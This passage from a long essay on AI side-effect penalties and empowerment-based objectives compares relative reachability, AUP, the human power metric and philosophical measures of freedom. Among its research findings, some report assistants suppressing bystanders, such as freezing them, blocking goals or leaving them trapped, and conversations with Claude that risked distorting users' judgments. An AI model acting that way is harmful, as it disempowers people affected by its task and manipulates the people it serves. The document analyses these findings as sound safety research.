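Here F(i) is the probability that the next task will be task i, N(i) is the number of steps the agent would need to finish it, and β sets how much future tasks matter. The full formula also averages over chance and spreads the bonus over time. Each task is to reach one particular state, and F is the same for all states. Rewarding reversibility is the special case in which the only possible next task is to restore the starting state.

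On its own, this bonus would make an agent take the sushi from the diner, since some possible tasks involve sushi. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this with an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing so far. The real agent gets credit for a task only if both agents could finish it, and only at the pace of the slower one. With γ at 0.99, if the real agent needs 5 steps for a task and the reference agent needs 10, the real agent gets 0.99^10, or about 0.90. The reference agent lets the diner eat the sushi, so the real agent gets no credit for tasks involving it. In a world without randomness, this gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. Krakovna told AXRP that she found the agreement reassuring, because the earlier formula had been somewhat ad hoc.

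The researchers tested the future-task bonus in a puzzle where an agent collects coins and can push boxes into places where they get permanently stuck. With two and three boxes, an agent rewarded for reversibility caused 2 and 3 side effects per episode, as many as an agent with no extra reward, because picking up a coin was already irreversible. The future-task agent caused none with two boxes, but the exact calculation ran out of memory with three. A neural-network approximation ran on both versions and caused an average of 0.53 and 1.04 side effects.

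The value judgment lies in the choice of F, the distribution over future tasks. A uniform F treats putting flowers in the vase and moving the vase one square to the left as equally likely requests. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that designers could learn F from human feedback. This would be an improvement for the vase, but the learned F would reflect the people who give the agent its orders. A uniform F includes leaving a field with a grave in it undisturbed, because it covers every state, but an F learned from a contractor's orders would not. The dead person's family wants the grave left alone, so they have no task to give the robot.

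In the interview, Krakovna was explaining the theory when she said that side effects wouldn't matter in a throwaway environment where nobody had any further tasks. That is true of a simulated room. But the contractor's robot will never return to that field, so to its owner the field is a throwaway environment too.

### Reading preferences from the way things stand

An AI system could look at what people have already done instead of imagining future requests. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), Alice asks a robot to go to a door but forgets to tell it not to break the vase in the middle of the room. The vase is fragile, yet it is still whole after Alice has been walking around the room for some time. She has probably been avoiding it, so she probably cares about it.

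Suppose the vase had a 20 per cent chance of surviving this long if Alice didn't care about it, and a 99 per cent chance if she did. Starting from even odds, seeing the vase intact raises the probability that she cares to about 83 per cent. The researchers' algorithm uses the same principle to search for the reward function that makes the present state most likely, given the pasts that could have led to it. It assumes that Alice usually, but not always, picks the better action.

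This can recover goals that an option-preserving penalty cannot. In one test, the robot had no task reward at all, but there were apples in a basket near some trees. It inferred that Alice wanted apples picked and picked them, while an agent using relative reachability left them on the trees. In another test, a toy train needed a new battery to keep running. Relative reachability treated using up a battery as damage. The robot that looked for Alice's preferences saw that one of two batteries had gone and the train was running, and it kept the train going. (It also inferred that Alice disliked batteries, since nothing it could see distinguished that from liking the train.)

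Shah and colleagues' method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The vase would have been intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot could learn nothing from its condition and walked through it. A robot using relative reachability left that vase intact. Shah and colleagues present this as a limitation of their method, and it applies to the orchid, which may have survived because nobody ever had a reason to go into the marsh. A path bending around a grave would be good evidence that somebody cares about it, but an unmarked grave may have no such path.

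The experiments relied on hand-written features, such as the number of broken vases, and on full knowledge of how the world works, assumptions the researchers call unrealistic. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced the hand-written features with learned ones. Their algorithm reproduced a specific skill in a physics simulator from a single snapshot of an agent that had mastered it.

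When an AI system infers preferences from the state of the world, it weights people's judgments by how much of that world they were able to arrange. If a landowner's dam has left the village downstream dry, a system that takes over the dam and models only one human will infer that people like the village dry. Similarly, a public building with steps and no ramp reflects what its builders thought of or could afford, and hardly reflects the wishes of someone in a wheelchair who has never been inside. The system would need a model of who could have changed what, but the 2019 tests modeled only one person, Alice.

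### Any goal a person might have

Heitzig and Potham build their set from possible human goals rather than actual preferences or tasks. A goal can be any set of states in which a person would count it as achieved. Their coverage condition requires every state to belong to at least one goal. Their neutrality condition requires a person's power to depend on how attainable her goals are, not on which goals they are. The astronomer's wish for a dark sky then counts as much as her neighbour's wish to see the pavement, however few astronomers there are. Of the sources for the set, this one is the most favourable to minorities.

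Coverage is a weak condition, though. A set with the single goal "anything at all" satisfies it, because that goal contains every state. Everyone would then always be certain to attain their only goal, and everyone's power would be log₂ 1 = 0 bits whatever the AI system did. So the designer still has to choose the goals. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this choice leaves room for distortion and manipulation, for instance because some goals come in many more variations than others. Their list of things that could go wrong includes a "convenient" set of goals that leads the system into wishful thinking.

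One proposal is to make each state a goal, but this brings back the dependence on how somebody describes the world. Another is to draw the goals from large language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about what people want. This would avoid the need for data about any particular person, but a goal that people seldom write about may be missing or represented imprecisely. For example, if an old language has only a few hundred speakers, they have probably written less about their hopes than the people who find their language inconvenient have written about theirs.

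Heitzig and Potham also sketch a compromise in which the system begins with all possible goals and gradually gives more weight to those that people seem to have. This would make the system more useful to most people in the village and bring back the street lights.

A neutral set of goals also gives equal weight, when measuring a man's power, to his wish to feed his children and his wish to see his neighbour humiliated. Anyone who finds this unacceptable wants a set that favours some goals over others.

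### Lists of protected capabilities

Political philosophers and economists have debated for decades what such a set should contain. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed judging how people are faring by what they are able to do and be. Heitzig and Potham say that this capability approach inspired their metric. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum turned it into a list of ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation with others; living with concern for other species; play; and control over one's political and material surroundings. She holds that a just society must bring everyone up to a threshold in each, and that plenty of one doesn't make up for a lack of another.

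AUP adds up changes across all its auxiliary goals, so a large harm to one can be hidden by small changes to the rest. A designer who built the auxiliary set from Nussbaum's list would instead set a minimum for each item and have the system avoid pushing anyone below it. The list would also exclude goals such as humiliating a neighbour.

Sen accepted that people have to decide which capabilities matter, but he refused to endorse one fixed list for every purpose. A list for measuring hunger need not suit a debate about disability, and he thought the people concerned should settle such lists in public discussion instead of receiving them from a theorist. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns asks anyone who draws up a list to write it down, defend it, explain the method behind it, and fit it to its context. She also wants them to draw up an ideal list before trimming it to what they can measure, and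 to leave out nothing important.

Thirty random reward functions do badly by these standards. Even if their designer publishes them, nobody can argue with them, because they don't mean anything. The astronomer could object to a list of goals. In defending impact measures that include human preferences, Krakovna makes the related argument that a separate, explicit term for low impact would make the whole reward function easier for people to interpret.

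Heitzig and Potham object that a list is difficult to compile, citing Robeyns, and that applying one requires an AI system with a deep understanding of what the items mean. The first objection is true, but leaving the list unwritten doesn't remove the difficulty. Their own proposal to draw goals from language models weakens the second objection, because it relies on systems that have much of that understanding.

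A harder problem is that the general wording of Nussbaum's list leaves more open to dispute than it seems to. The region's officials could cite the item on imagination and thought to argue for moving the schools into the majority language, and the old speakers could cite the same item to argue against it. Nussbaum expects each society to work out the details through its own institutions, so an AI system with her list would still have to wait for those decisions or guess. The list might not protect the orchid either. Its item on other species protects people's ability to live with concern for plants and animals, and a region with plenty of other flowers might stay above that threshold after the last orchid had gone.

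## Counting and weighting options

Once a designer has chosen which states or goals to protect, she has to combine them into one number. The simplest way is to give each the same weight, as relative reachability does when it averages over all states. How much a thing counts then depends on how many states she happens to list for it, even though equal weights seem fair because she never has to say that one state matters more than another.

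### A lamp in the shed

Suppose an AI system looks after a smallholding that its designer has described with 10 possible states. Demolishing the shed would make 2 of them permanently unreachable, and felling the orchard would make 3 unreachable. Ignoring discounting, the average loss of reachability is 0.2 for the shed and 0.3 for the orchard. If the system has to clear either the shed or the orchard for a driveway, it demolishes the shed.

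A colleague then adds a detail the designer left out, a four-setting lamp in the shed. Each of the 2 states that need the shed becomes 4, so the list grows from 10 states to 16. Demolishing the shed now rules out 8 of the 16, a loss of 0.5, while felling the orchard still rules out 3, a loss of about 0.19. The system therefore fells the orchard, although nothing on the smallholding has changed.

The designer could take the lamp out again, but then she would be deciding that its setting doesn't matter. That is reasonable if the lamp only lights the shed, but much less so if it keeps newborn lambs warm.

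Krakovna and colleagues describe a softer kind of reachability, but it does not reverse the result. The agent gets partial credit, e^(−δ), for reaching a state at distance δ from the one in question, and exact sameness is the special case in which every other state is infinitely far away. If the lamp jammed on one setting, this version would treat the loss of the other three as small. But once the shed is gone, no remaining state resembles any of the 8, so all 8 still count as full losses. To reverse the result, the designer has to choose unequal weights, such as a quarter of a share for each lamp setting.

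AUP has a similar problem with the scale on which a designer scores each goal, because it divides the penalty by the total reward attainable across all goals, as Naiff and Goel note. In the factory example, the robot lost 11 out of a possible 30 by smashing the machine, a penalty of 0.37 before scaling. If the designer had scored clean floors out of 100 instead of 10, the robot would have lost 20 out of 120, a penalty of 0.17, even though a robot pursuing clean floors would behave the same on either scale.

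Empowerment depends on what the designer chooses to record about outcomes. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) counts outcomes as states of the agent's sensors, so a robot beside the lamp gets 2 bits of empowerment from the lamp if it can sense all four settings, and none if it can't sense light. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by defining empowerment relative to an "output lens", a rule that selects which features of the outcome to record and can be designed to hide the rest.

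### Three conditions that lead to counting

Economists arrived at equal weights by asking how to rank opportunity sets by freedom alone, without using anyone's preferences. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three conditions:

- No choice: all sets with only one option offer the same freedom.
- Gain from a second option: two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
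- Independence: adding the same new option to two sets, or removing the same option from both, doesn't change how they compare.

They proved that only one ranking meets all three, the ranking that counts the options in each set.

An example with ways of getting to work shows why. Having only the train offers as much freedom as having only the bus, because neither gives any choice. By independence, the two sets still offer equal freedom when we add a bicycle to each, so train and bicycle equal bus and bicycle. Having only a bicycle also equals having only a car, and adding the bus to both makes bus and bicycle equal bus and car. Train and bicycle therefore equal bus and car, though the two sets share no options. Repeating these steps shows that any two sets of the same size are equal. Train and bus offer more freedom than the train alone, so adding a bicycle to both shows that three options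 offer more freedom than two. The same step shows that four offer more than three, and so on.

Pattanaik and Xu called their conditions plausible but the resulting principle "naive". Garnett (2016), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, recalls their example of a person who can travel by blue car or by train. This person seems to have more freedom of choice than someone with a blue car and a red car, but counting ranks them equal. The independence condition causes the problem. The train alone ranks equal to the red car alone, so adding a blue car to each must leave them equal, even though a blue car adds little for someone who already has a red one. Anyone who rejects counting must give up at least one of the conditions.

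Foster relaxes the conditions to see which one produces the result. If a second option may leave freedom unchanged instead of always increasing it, the conditions allow two rankings, counting and one in which all sets tie. If independence applies to adding options but not to removing them, the conditions allow a family of rankings that count options up to some limit and ignore any beyond it. None of these rankings depends on what the options are. Foster concludes that the no-choice condition is the main source of the result. He suggests that dropping it might allow a weighted count, in which each option has its own value, but someone would then have to supply those values.

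Relative reachability has the no-choice condition built into its equal weights, under which losing any one state costs as much as losing any other.

### Options that add little or nothing

Suppose a woman can choose among three condemned flats, while her sister can choose between two in good condition. If we measure freedom by counting options, the first woman has more, even though she would refuse all three. Amartya Sen wrote in 1990 (quoted by Garnett) that we find it "absurd to dissociate the extent of our freedom from our preferences".

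Someone who counts options can reply that the amount of freedom differs from its value. Garnett compares freedom to a bag of apples: having better apples doesn't mean having more of them. On this view the first woman has more freedom, but it is worth less. Counting can then still measure the amount of freedom, but an AI designer needs to know what to protect, and few people would want a system to protect three condemned flats rather than two sound ones.

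Standard economics instead values a set of options by its best option. Sen (1987) points out in *Freedom of Choice* that a consumer who loses every option except the one she would have chosen then counts as just as well off as before. In Foster's example, a graduate named Jill chooses her favourite occupation, civil engineering. By this standard, it makes no difference whether she had any others to choose from. An AI system that valued options this way could predict what each person would choose and remove every other option.

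Kreps's example of a diner who doesn't yet know her mood gives one reason to object. Sen thinks there may be a loss even when the prediction is certain, because choosing may be valuable in itself. He also distinguishes how much freedom a person has from how much that freedom contributes to her wellbeing, which economists had treated as one question.

Counting also lets a system raise its score with options nobody wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant maximising a person's empowerment can choose an interface that gives her enormous influence over details irrelevant to all her possible goals, instead of one that would let her attain any of them. For example, a panel of ten switches, each controlling one light, can produce 1,024 patterns and so gives a man 10 bits of empowerment. A wheelchair that can take him to any of eight places gives him 3 bits. The lights don't count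 in the human power metric if no goal in its set depends on them. But one proposal for choosing the set is to make every state a goal, and then each of the 1,024 patterns counts as a goal.

Near-identical options inflate a count in the same way. Garnett imagines a fridge with fifty identical cans of Coke and another with five hundred, and a state that allows only heterosexual marriage but offers the licence in many fonts. In both cases people gain more options but hardly any more variety. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, proposed comparing sets of options by the range they cover, and worked out how to settle cases where range and number give different rankings.

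Measuring range requires judging which options are alike. Garnett takes an example from the philosopher Lawrence Crocker, who thought that a person free to be a baseball pitcher or a poet is freer than one free to be a pitcher or a shortstop, another position on the same team. Sorting by first letter would instead group "pitcher" with "poet" and leave out "shortstop". People don't sort careers that way because their practical interests don't depend on it.

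Such judgments rest on interests, but Garnett observes that people who disagree about morals can often share the judgments. Two people with opposite views on abortion can agree that a choice between two packets of contraceptives is narrower than a choice between contraception and abortion. This agreement has limits, since the officials in the region with the old language might see lessons in two languages as the same lessons given twice, while speakers of that language would see them as two different educations.

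### Whether anyone can measure freedom without evaluating it

Since at least 1979, philosophers have argued about whether freedom can be measured by counting options. That year, Charles Taylor compared Britain with communist Albania. Albania had banned religion, but it had few traffic lights, so the British state probably restricted more individual acts each day. Taylor thought it absurd to conclude that Albanians were freer. He argued that worship matters more in people's lives than driving through a junction without stopping, so a measure of freedom has to include judgments of significance.

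Ian Carter's *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) defends a measure that avoids value judgments. It distinguishes the specific value of being free to do a particular thing, such as practising a religion, from the non-specific value of being free at all. People can be wrong about which freedoms matter, which is a reason to want more freedom of any kind. Carter therefore measures freedom by how much a person can physically change her surroundings. This measure handles the lamp example well, since moving the dial through its four positions changes very little.

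Carter argues that measuring options by physical extent also avoids overcounting near-identical ones. A choice of twenty-one brands of washing powder needn't give a person three times as much freedom as a choice of seven. The first brand lets her wash her clothes, and a second that does the same job adds only the option of taking a different box off the shelf. But Carter's formula counts combinations of actions that a person can perform together. The philosopher Matthew Kramer pointed out that the formula therefore counts washing clothes again with each brand. Carter conceded the inconsistency and said he would like to think the formula was at fault.

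Garnett adds a problem that a better formula would not fix. One restaurant lists fifty different wines and another lists fifty merlots, all with the same strength and price. Drinking any of them has much the same physical effects, so the two lists are about equal in physical extent, but the first is far more varied. To rule out the possibility that the varied list might open up other options later, Garnett suggests imagining that the drinkers are prisoners choosing a last drink before execution.

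One compromise is to measure freedom partly by its physical extent and partly by the value of the particular freedoms. Critics say that a measure of freedom should capture its non-specific value, and that including specific value prevents this. Shnayderman (2019), in *Overall Freedom Measurement and Evaluation*, replies that people make similar evaluations when they measure ordinary things such as food, which we usually measure in calories and seldom by how well it satisfies hunger. Shnayderman thinks this is probably because rich Western societies see obesity as a greater threat than hunger. The comparison is good evidence that a measure can involve evaluation and still be a measure. It also shows that the evaluation can favour some people over others, since someone short of food might have chosen to measure it by how well it satisfies hunger.

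Garnett accepts that significance matters but argues that a neutral measure also needs a plain count of options. The argument concerns liberal states, which try not to take sides in their citizens' disputes about how to live. A state has reason for this restraint because it may be wrong about what is valuable, everyone can learn from other people's experiments in living, and a good life includes acting on one's own judgment. These reasons also support giving people options that officials think have little value.

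Variety seems at first to serve these reasons for neutrality better than number does. If a woman is wrong to think that a blue car is the best way for her to travel, having a train available protects her from the mistake better than having a red car would. But judging variety requires classifying options, and officials can be wrong or partisan about that too. The same reasons therefore count against relying entirely on variety, and Garnett concludes that the measure should combine specific value, variety and number. How much weight each deserves depends on how strong the reasons for neutrality are. Garnett thinks philosophical argument can settle that in principle, but liberals currently disagree about it.

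In 2003 the economist Robert Sugden raised an objection similar to the lamp problem. He argued that nobody can list options without assuming what people might reasonably want to choose, so every measure is "biased against individuality and originality". Carter's physical measure uses a physicist's description of the world, and Sugden asked why a biologist's or an artist's should count for less.

Carter replied that a measure can be neutral between rival ethical views even if people need values to justify using it. Garnett reads Sugden as arguing that no measure can meet the demand for neutrality, and answers that our reasons for valuing opportunity also help show how options should be listed. That is a good reply to the claim that measurement is impossible. But a designer who includes a count of options in an objective still has to defend her list, and the farmer with the lambs may want a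 different one.

### A few sure options or more uncertain ones

In the real world options are seldom simply open or closed. The human power metric allows for this by using C, a person's discounted chance of attaining each goal. In symbols, her power is

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum is over all her possible goals and ζ is greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from seven conditions:

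| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Neutrality | Power depends on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are |
| Monotonicity | Making any goal more attainable increases power, without sudden jumps |
| Independence | A goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which of them gives more power |
| Unreachable goals | Adding a goal that the person cannot attain changes nothing |
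| Reliability | Moving some attainability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power |
| Delay | Discounting all goals by the same factor doesn't change which situation gives more power |
| Composition | A person's power over two unrelated parts of her life adds up |

Neutrality, monotonicity, independence and the rule about unreachable goals imply that power depends on a sum with one term per goal. Reliability requires each term to grow at an increasing rate as C rises. The delay condition implies that each term equals C^ζ, and the composition condition requires taking the logarithm of the sum.

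If each goal is either certain or impossible, the sum is the number of attainable goals, so the objections to counting apply to it too. Suppose the goals are to travel by blue car, by red car and by train. A woman who can surely travel by blue car or by red car has 1 bit of power, and so does a woman who can surely travel by blue car or by train.

When success is uncertain, the value of ζ can determine which set of options counts as giving a person more power. Suppose a school-leaver can take one of two training schemes. One qualifies her for two jobs, either of which she would certainly get. The other qualifies her for four, each with a 60 per cent chance if she applied. Leaving aside any goal that her present situation already meets, the first scheme gives her log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power for any ζ. If ζ is 2, the second gives her log₂ (4 × 0.6²), or about 0.53 bits, so an AI system designed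 to increase her power would steer her towards the two certain jobs. If ζ is 1.1, the second gives her about 1.19 bits, and the system would steer her towards the four uncertain jobs. The two schemes are equal when ζ is about 1.36.

A school-leaver with a family to support may well want the certain jobs, while one who dreads both of them would want the chance of something else, and neither is making a mistake about probability. Heitzig and Potham list ζ among their normative parameters, but their arguments for setting it at 2 are mostly mathematical. A person who can bring about any of k outcomes at will has log₂ k bits. If each outcome has a chance of 1/k whatever she does, the formula gives (1 − ζ) log₂ k. They interpret the second case as nature having all the power and the person none, and they think the two values should be equally far from zero on opposite sides. With four outcomes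 that means 2 bits and −2 bits, which requires ζ to be 2. This symmetry doesn't give the school-leaver a reason to choose one scheme over the other.

The reliability condition is also a value judgment. Suppose a woman has a 90 per cent chance of getting to her doctor if she tries and a 30 per cent chance of getting to her church. With ζ at 2, the sum of the squared chances is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. If an AI system changes the bus times so that the chances become 100 and 20 per cent, the sum rises to 1 + 0.04 = 1.04, so the change counts as an increase in her power.

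Heitzig and Potham defend the condition by saying that a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than one who can choose between two coin tosses. Almost everyone would agree, but any measure that rewards higher chances ranks the two cases the same way. A better test compares having one certain goal and one impossible goal with having a 50% chance at each, since the chances add up to the same total. Certainty has some advantage here, because people can plan around what they are sure of. But someone who thinks that nobody should lose all access to a central part of their life has reason to reject the condition.

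### When a shorter menu gives more power

People make mistakes when they choose, and more options give them more ways to go wrong. Heitzig and Potham model a person who faces k options, each leading to a different goal, and picks the one she wants with probability

e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where β measures how reliably she chooses. If e^β is 10, she is ten times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other one. Her power is greatest when k is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is 9 options if ζ is 2 and 90 if ζ is 1.1.

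| Options | Chance of picking the one she wants | Power at ζ = 2 | Power at ζ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 0.72 bits | 0.85 bits |
| 9 | 56% | 1.47 bits | 2.24 bits |
| 90 | 10% | −0.12 bits | 2.85 bits |
| 1,000 | 1% | −3.35 bits | 2.64 bits |

Kreps assumed that a larger menu is never worse, which is true for someone who always orders what she wants. Heitzig and Potham model a person who doesn't always do so. They see it as an advantage of their metric that a system using it would not overwhelm her with options, whereas one maximising her empowerment would offer as many as possible. A pension scheme with nine funds, for example, may well serve most savers better than one with a thousand. Their metric has this advantage only if ζ is greater than 1, because at exactly 1 every extra option adds a little power.

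The formula measures how many options there are, but not what they are. By neutrality, any nine options that the person can pick equally reliably give her the same power, so the system has no reason to keep the fund that excludes arms manufacturers and drop one that duplicates another. Whoever decides which nine to keep is choosing between sets that the metric scores equally.

The best menu length also depends on how reliably the system thinks the person chooses. If it thinks e^β is 100, the best menu at ζ = 2 has 99 options instead of 9. A system that underestimates someone will therefore offer her fewer options, and she may never see the ones it left out. The model also assumes that every added option makes a mistake more likely, but a library with a good catalogue can add books without confusing its readers. Heitzig and Potham note that if β varies with circumstances, the system has a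 reason to create circumstances in which people choose more reliably. It could then improve the catalogue instead of removing books.

### What counts as one action

Adding duplicate actions does not change an agent's empowerment. Suppose an agent has 100 buttons, of which 99 do the same thing and one does something else. If it pressed them all equally often, its actions would carry only about 0.08 bits of information about the result, because it would rarely press the odd button. But empowerment is calculated using the mix of actions that carries the most information. Here that means pressing the odd button half the time, which gives 1 bit. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives this resistance to large numbers of equivalent actions as a reason to prefer empowerment to a simpler measure that assumes equal frequencies.

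The measure still depends on how the designer divides behaviour into actions and how many actions ahead she looks. Suppose 10,000 lockers each open with a different four-digit code, a person at the keypad knows all the codes, and the designer records only which locker is open. If an action is one keypress and she looks one action ahead, no locker can open and the person's empowerment is 0. If an action is typing a whole code, the person's empowerment is log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. Someone at a junction of four corridors, with 2 bits, would have more empowerment than the person at the keypad in the first case and far less in the second.

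Looking further ahead would remove this difference, but the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* describes a shortcut that keeps only the sequences that contribute most to empowerment and treats each as a single action when building longer ones. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* instead leaves out sequences that would exceed the agent's starting budget. This restriction is sensible, but it means that two people at the same keypad can have different empowerment because one has a smaller starting budget.

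Empowerment does not depend on how well people know what their actions do. A visitor has as much empowerment in a lift with scrambled buttons as in one with correct labels, because each button still leads to a different floor. If the system's model of her behaviour is right, the human power metric would not count the floors she fails to reach because she trusts the labels. Heitzig and Potham show that in a simple one-step choice where each outcome is a goal, the power of a person who never errs is at least as great as her empowerment when ζ is 1, but that this can fail if she makes mistakes.

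Ruiz-Serra and colleagues tested how much such differences matter by scoring states in randomly generated one-step environments on three measures: empowerment, the human power metric, and how much a person's behaviour reveals about her goal. They excluded irrelevant influence and scrambled outcomes from these environments, and the three scores tended to rise and fall together. Even so, the measures agreed on which state was best only about half the time.

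## Whose options count

Relative reachability and AUP measure the agent's own abilities, which protects the people around it when they need the same things as the agent. A wheeled robot that breaks the only lift in a building loses access to the upper floors, as does everyone who can't climb stairs, so a penalty on the robot's own losses protects them too.

The broken lift only slightly delays a robot that can climb stairs, but it keeps a woman who uses a wheelchair from reaching the upper floors. The measure also fails when the robot competes with people. A robot that pockets the only key to a workshop can still get in, so relative reachability gives it no reason to put the key back. AUP might penalize the robot for becoming more able to enter, but the penalty would be the same if everyone else had a spare key.

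Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) also point out, in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, that a state can remain reachable even though a person's own actions no longer affect whether it comes about. For example, a care home might wheel all its residents into the garden at three o'clock and lock the door for the rest of the day. Every resident still gets to the garden, but none of them can choose whether or when to go. A designer who cares about that choice has to measure directly how much people's own actions affect what happens.

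### Assistants that widen one person's options

In *AvE* (2020), Yuqing Du and colleagues rewarded assistive agents for increasing a person's empowerment. They wanted an alternative to inferring her goal, which can fail when the assistant has a poor model of her. Without inferring which room someone is heading for, a robot can calculate that opening more doors would increase her empowerment.

Calculating empowerment exactly takes a lot of computation, so Du and colleagues used a substitute that takes less. According to *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, the substitute is based on how much a person's final position varies when she acts at random. By that standard, an empty car park scores higher than a small office with a telephone. Du and colleagues believed they were the first to use the idea successfully with real people. Their assistant could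 not outperform one that knew the person's goal, but in some cases it did better than assistants that tried to infer the goal.

In 2024 Vivek Myers and colleagues instead used effective empowerment, which is the information carried by the actions a person actually tends to take. Someone who could go to four different places but always takes the same action has an effective empowerment of 0. A designer who adopts this measure has decided that a person who keeps to her habits has little power, even if she has many options.

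*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. Such assistants often guess wrongly about a design decision and write a long block that the programmer has to fix. Ellis and colleagues trained theirs to write only the predictable part and stop where a real choice begins. They cut off human-written programs at random points and used a language model to estimate how likely each further piece of text was. The assistant learned to produce the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold.

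Suppose the threshold is 0.25 and the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3. The running product is 0.9, 0.72, 0.65 and then 0.19, so the assistant writes three pieces and leaves the fourth to the programmer.

In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often and later deleted 26 per cent fewer of the characters they had accepted. With simulated programmers, it raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192 per cent over a conventionally trained assistant. The study is small, but its results all favour this assistant, and people really use such tools for this job.

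A user's preference is still weak evidence about her options. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for exchanges that risked distorting a user's view of reality, or leading her to judgments or actions that were not true to her values. In some, the assistant wrote an entire sensitive personal message, which the user then seemed to send word for word. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations where these risks were greater.

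*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, rewards them for supporting learning, partly because learning helps a person shape her future. In one kind of test, a simulated student asks for guidance without the answer, and the assistant scores well if it helps without revealing it. The coding assistant's training doesn't account for effects on learning. When the assistant writes the routine code, a beginner reaches her next decision sooner, but she may never learn to write that code herself.

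### The person next to the user

Each of these assistants serves one person. In a paper that first appeared in November 2025, Yang and colleagues studied what happens to a bystander, a person affected by an AI system that serves someone else. In their example, an assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so her colleagues can no longer arrange their own work.

Disempower-Grid is a set of five-by-five gridworlds with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each walk to a goal square by the shortest path, and a new goal appears whenever one of them arrives. Only the assistant learns. In one version, it is rewarded for the user's effective empowerment over the next three steps and has no information about anyone's goal. In the other, it is rewarded for helping with the user's inferred goal. Neither reward accounts for the bystander.

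Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of ability. In each layout, they added up the bystander's empowerment over an episode, once with the trained assistant and once with an assistant that acted at random. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the total was lower with the trained assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Layouts with disempowerment, maximizing the user's empowerment | Layouts with disempowerment, helping with the user's inferred goal |
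|---|---|---|
| Push boxes beside it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes beside it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Disempowerment did not rise steadily with the assistant's ability. At the two lower levels of ability, the difference between the objectives was small enough to be due to chance. At the two higher levels it was large, because a more capable assistant can do more of whatever its objective favours. Yang and colleagues suspect that the assistant with an inferred goal treated the bystander's movements as interference and used freezing to stop them. The empowerment-maximizing assistant assumed that the bystander moves at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had already allowed for her movements and had less reason to stop them.

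Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when disempowerment must occur. They call an action a tradeoff if it raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's. Suppose a trained assistant takes five more tradeoffs than a random one would, each lowering the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.3 bits, while everything else it does raises her empowerment by at most 1 bit. She then loses at least 0.5 bits. The theorem mostly adds up gains and losses, but it explains why the same layout can be harmless with one objective and harmful with another, since the opportunity for tradeoffs matters only if the assistant takes it.

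The researchers examined the layouts with the most severe disempowerment to see how the harm came about. One assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes to form a narrow gap and stood in it. In a third layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box at any time but left it there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner.

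The trapped bystander counts as disempowered only because the reference is an assistant acting at random, which would sometimes shift the box by accident. If the reference were an assistant that did nothing, she would count as having lost nothing. The random reference also changes with the assistant's abilities. A random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes do so, which presumably makes it easier for a trained assistant to look good by comparison. This could account for part of the fall to 27 per cent.

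In these percentages, Yang and colleagues count any loss to the bystander, however small. If training had no systematic effect on her, she would still do slightly worse than with the random assistant in about half the layouts. Most of the figures in the table are close to half. The 96 per cent is far above that and is strong evidence that an assistant devoted to one person's goal will suppress someone else if it has the means. The 27 and 31 per cent suggest that maximizing the user's empowerment often left the bystander no worse off than random behaviour did.

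The obvious remedy is to count the bystander's empowerment too. Yang and colleagues tested this in 110 other layouts, where people had to pick up a key before entering a goal. An assistant trained to maximize only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Training it to maximize the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached her goals more often, but the user reached hers less often.

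Yang and colleagues gave the two people equal weight and say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritize. Someone who paid for a robot may object to it serving a stranger equally, while the stranger, who never agreed to have the robot around, may object to being given less weight. The method also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which is realistic with one colleague but hardly on a crowded street.

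### Putting a weight on other people

An earlier proposal made the weights explicit. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, rewarded an agent partly for how well others could do, given their own abilities and aims. When everyone acts at the same time, the agent's reward at each step is

α₁ · r₁ + Σᵢ αᵢ · E[rᵢ]

where r₁ is its own reward, E[rᵢ] is the reward it expects person i to receive, and the α's are "caring coefficients". When others arrive only after the agent has finished, the agent instead gets a final reward for the situation it leaves them.

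A test of this used a gridworld where two agents each need the only key to a factory. With α₁ set to 1, the results depended on α₂, the weight on the other agent.

| Weight on the other agent | Behaviour | First agent's reward | Other agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
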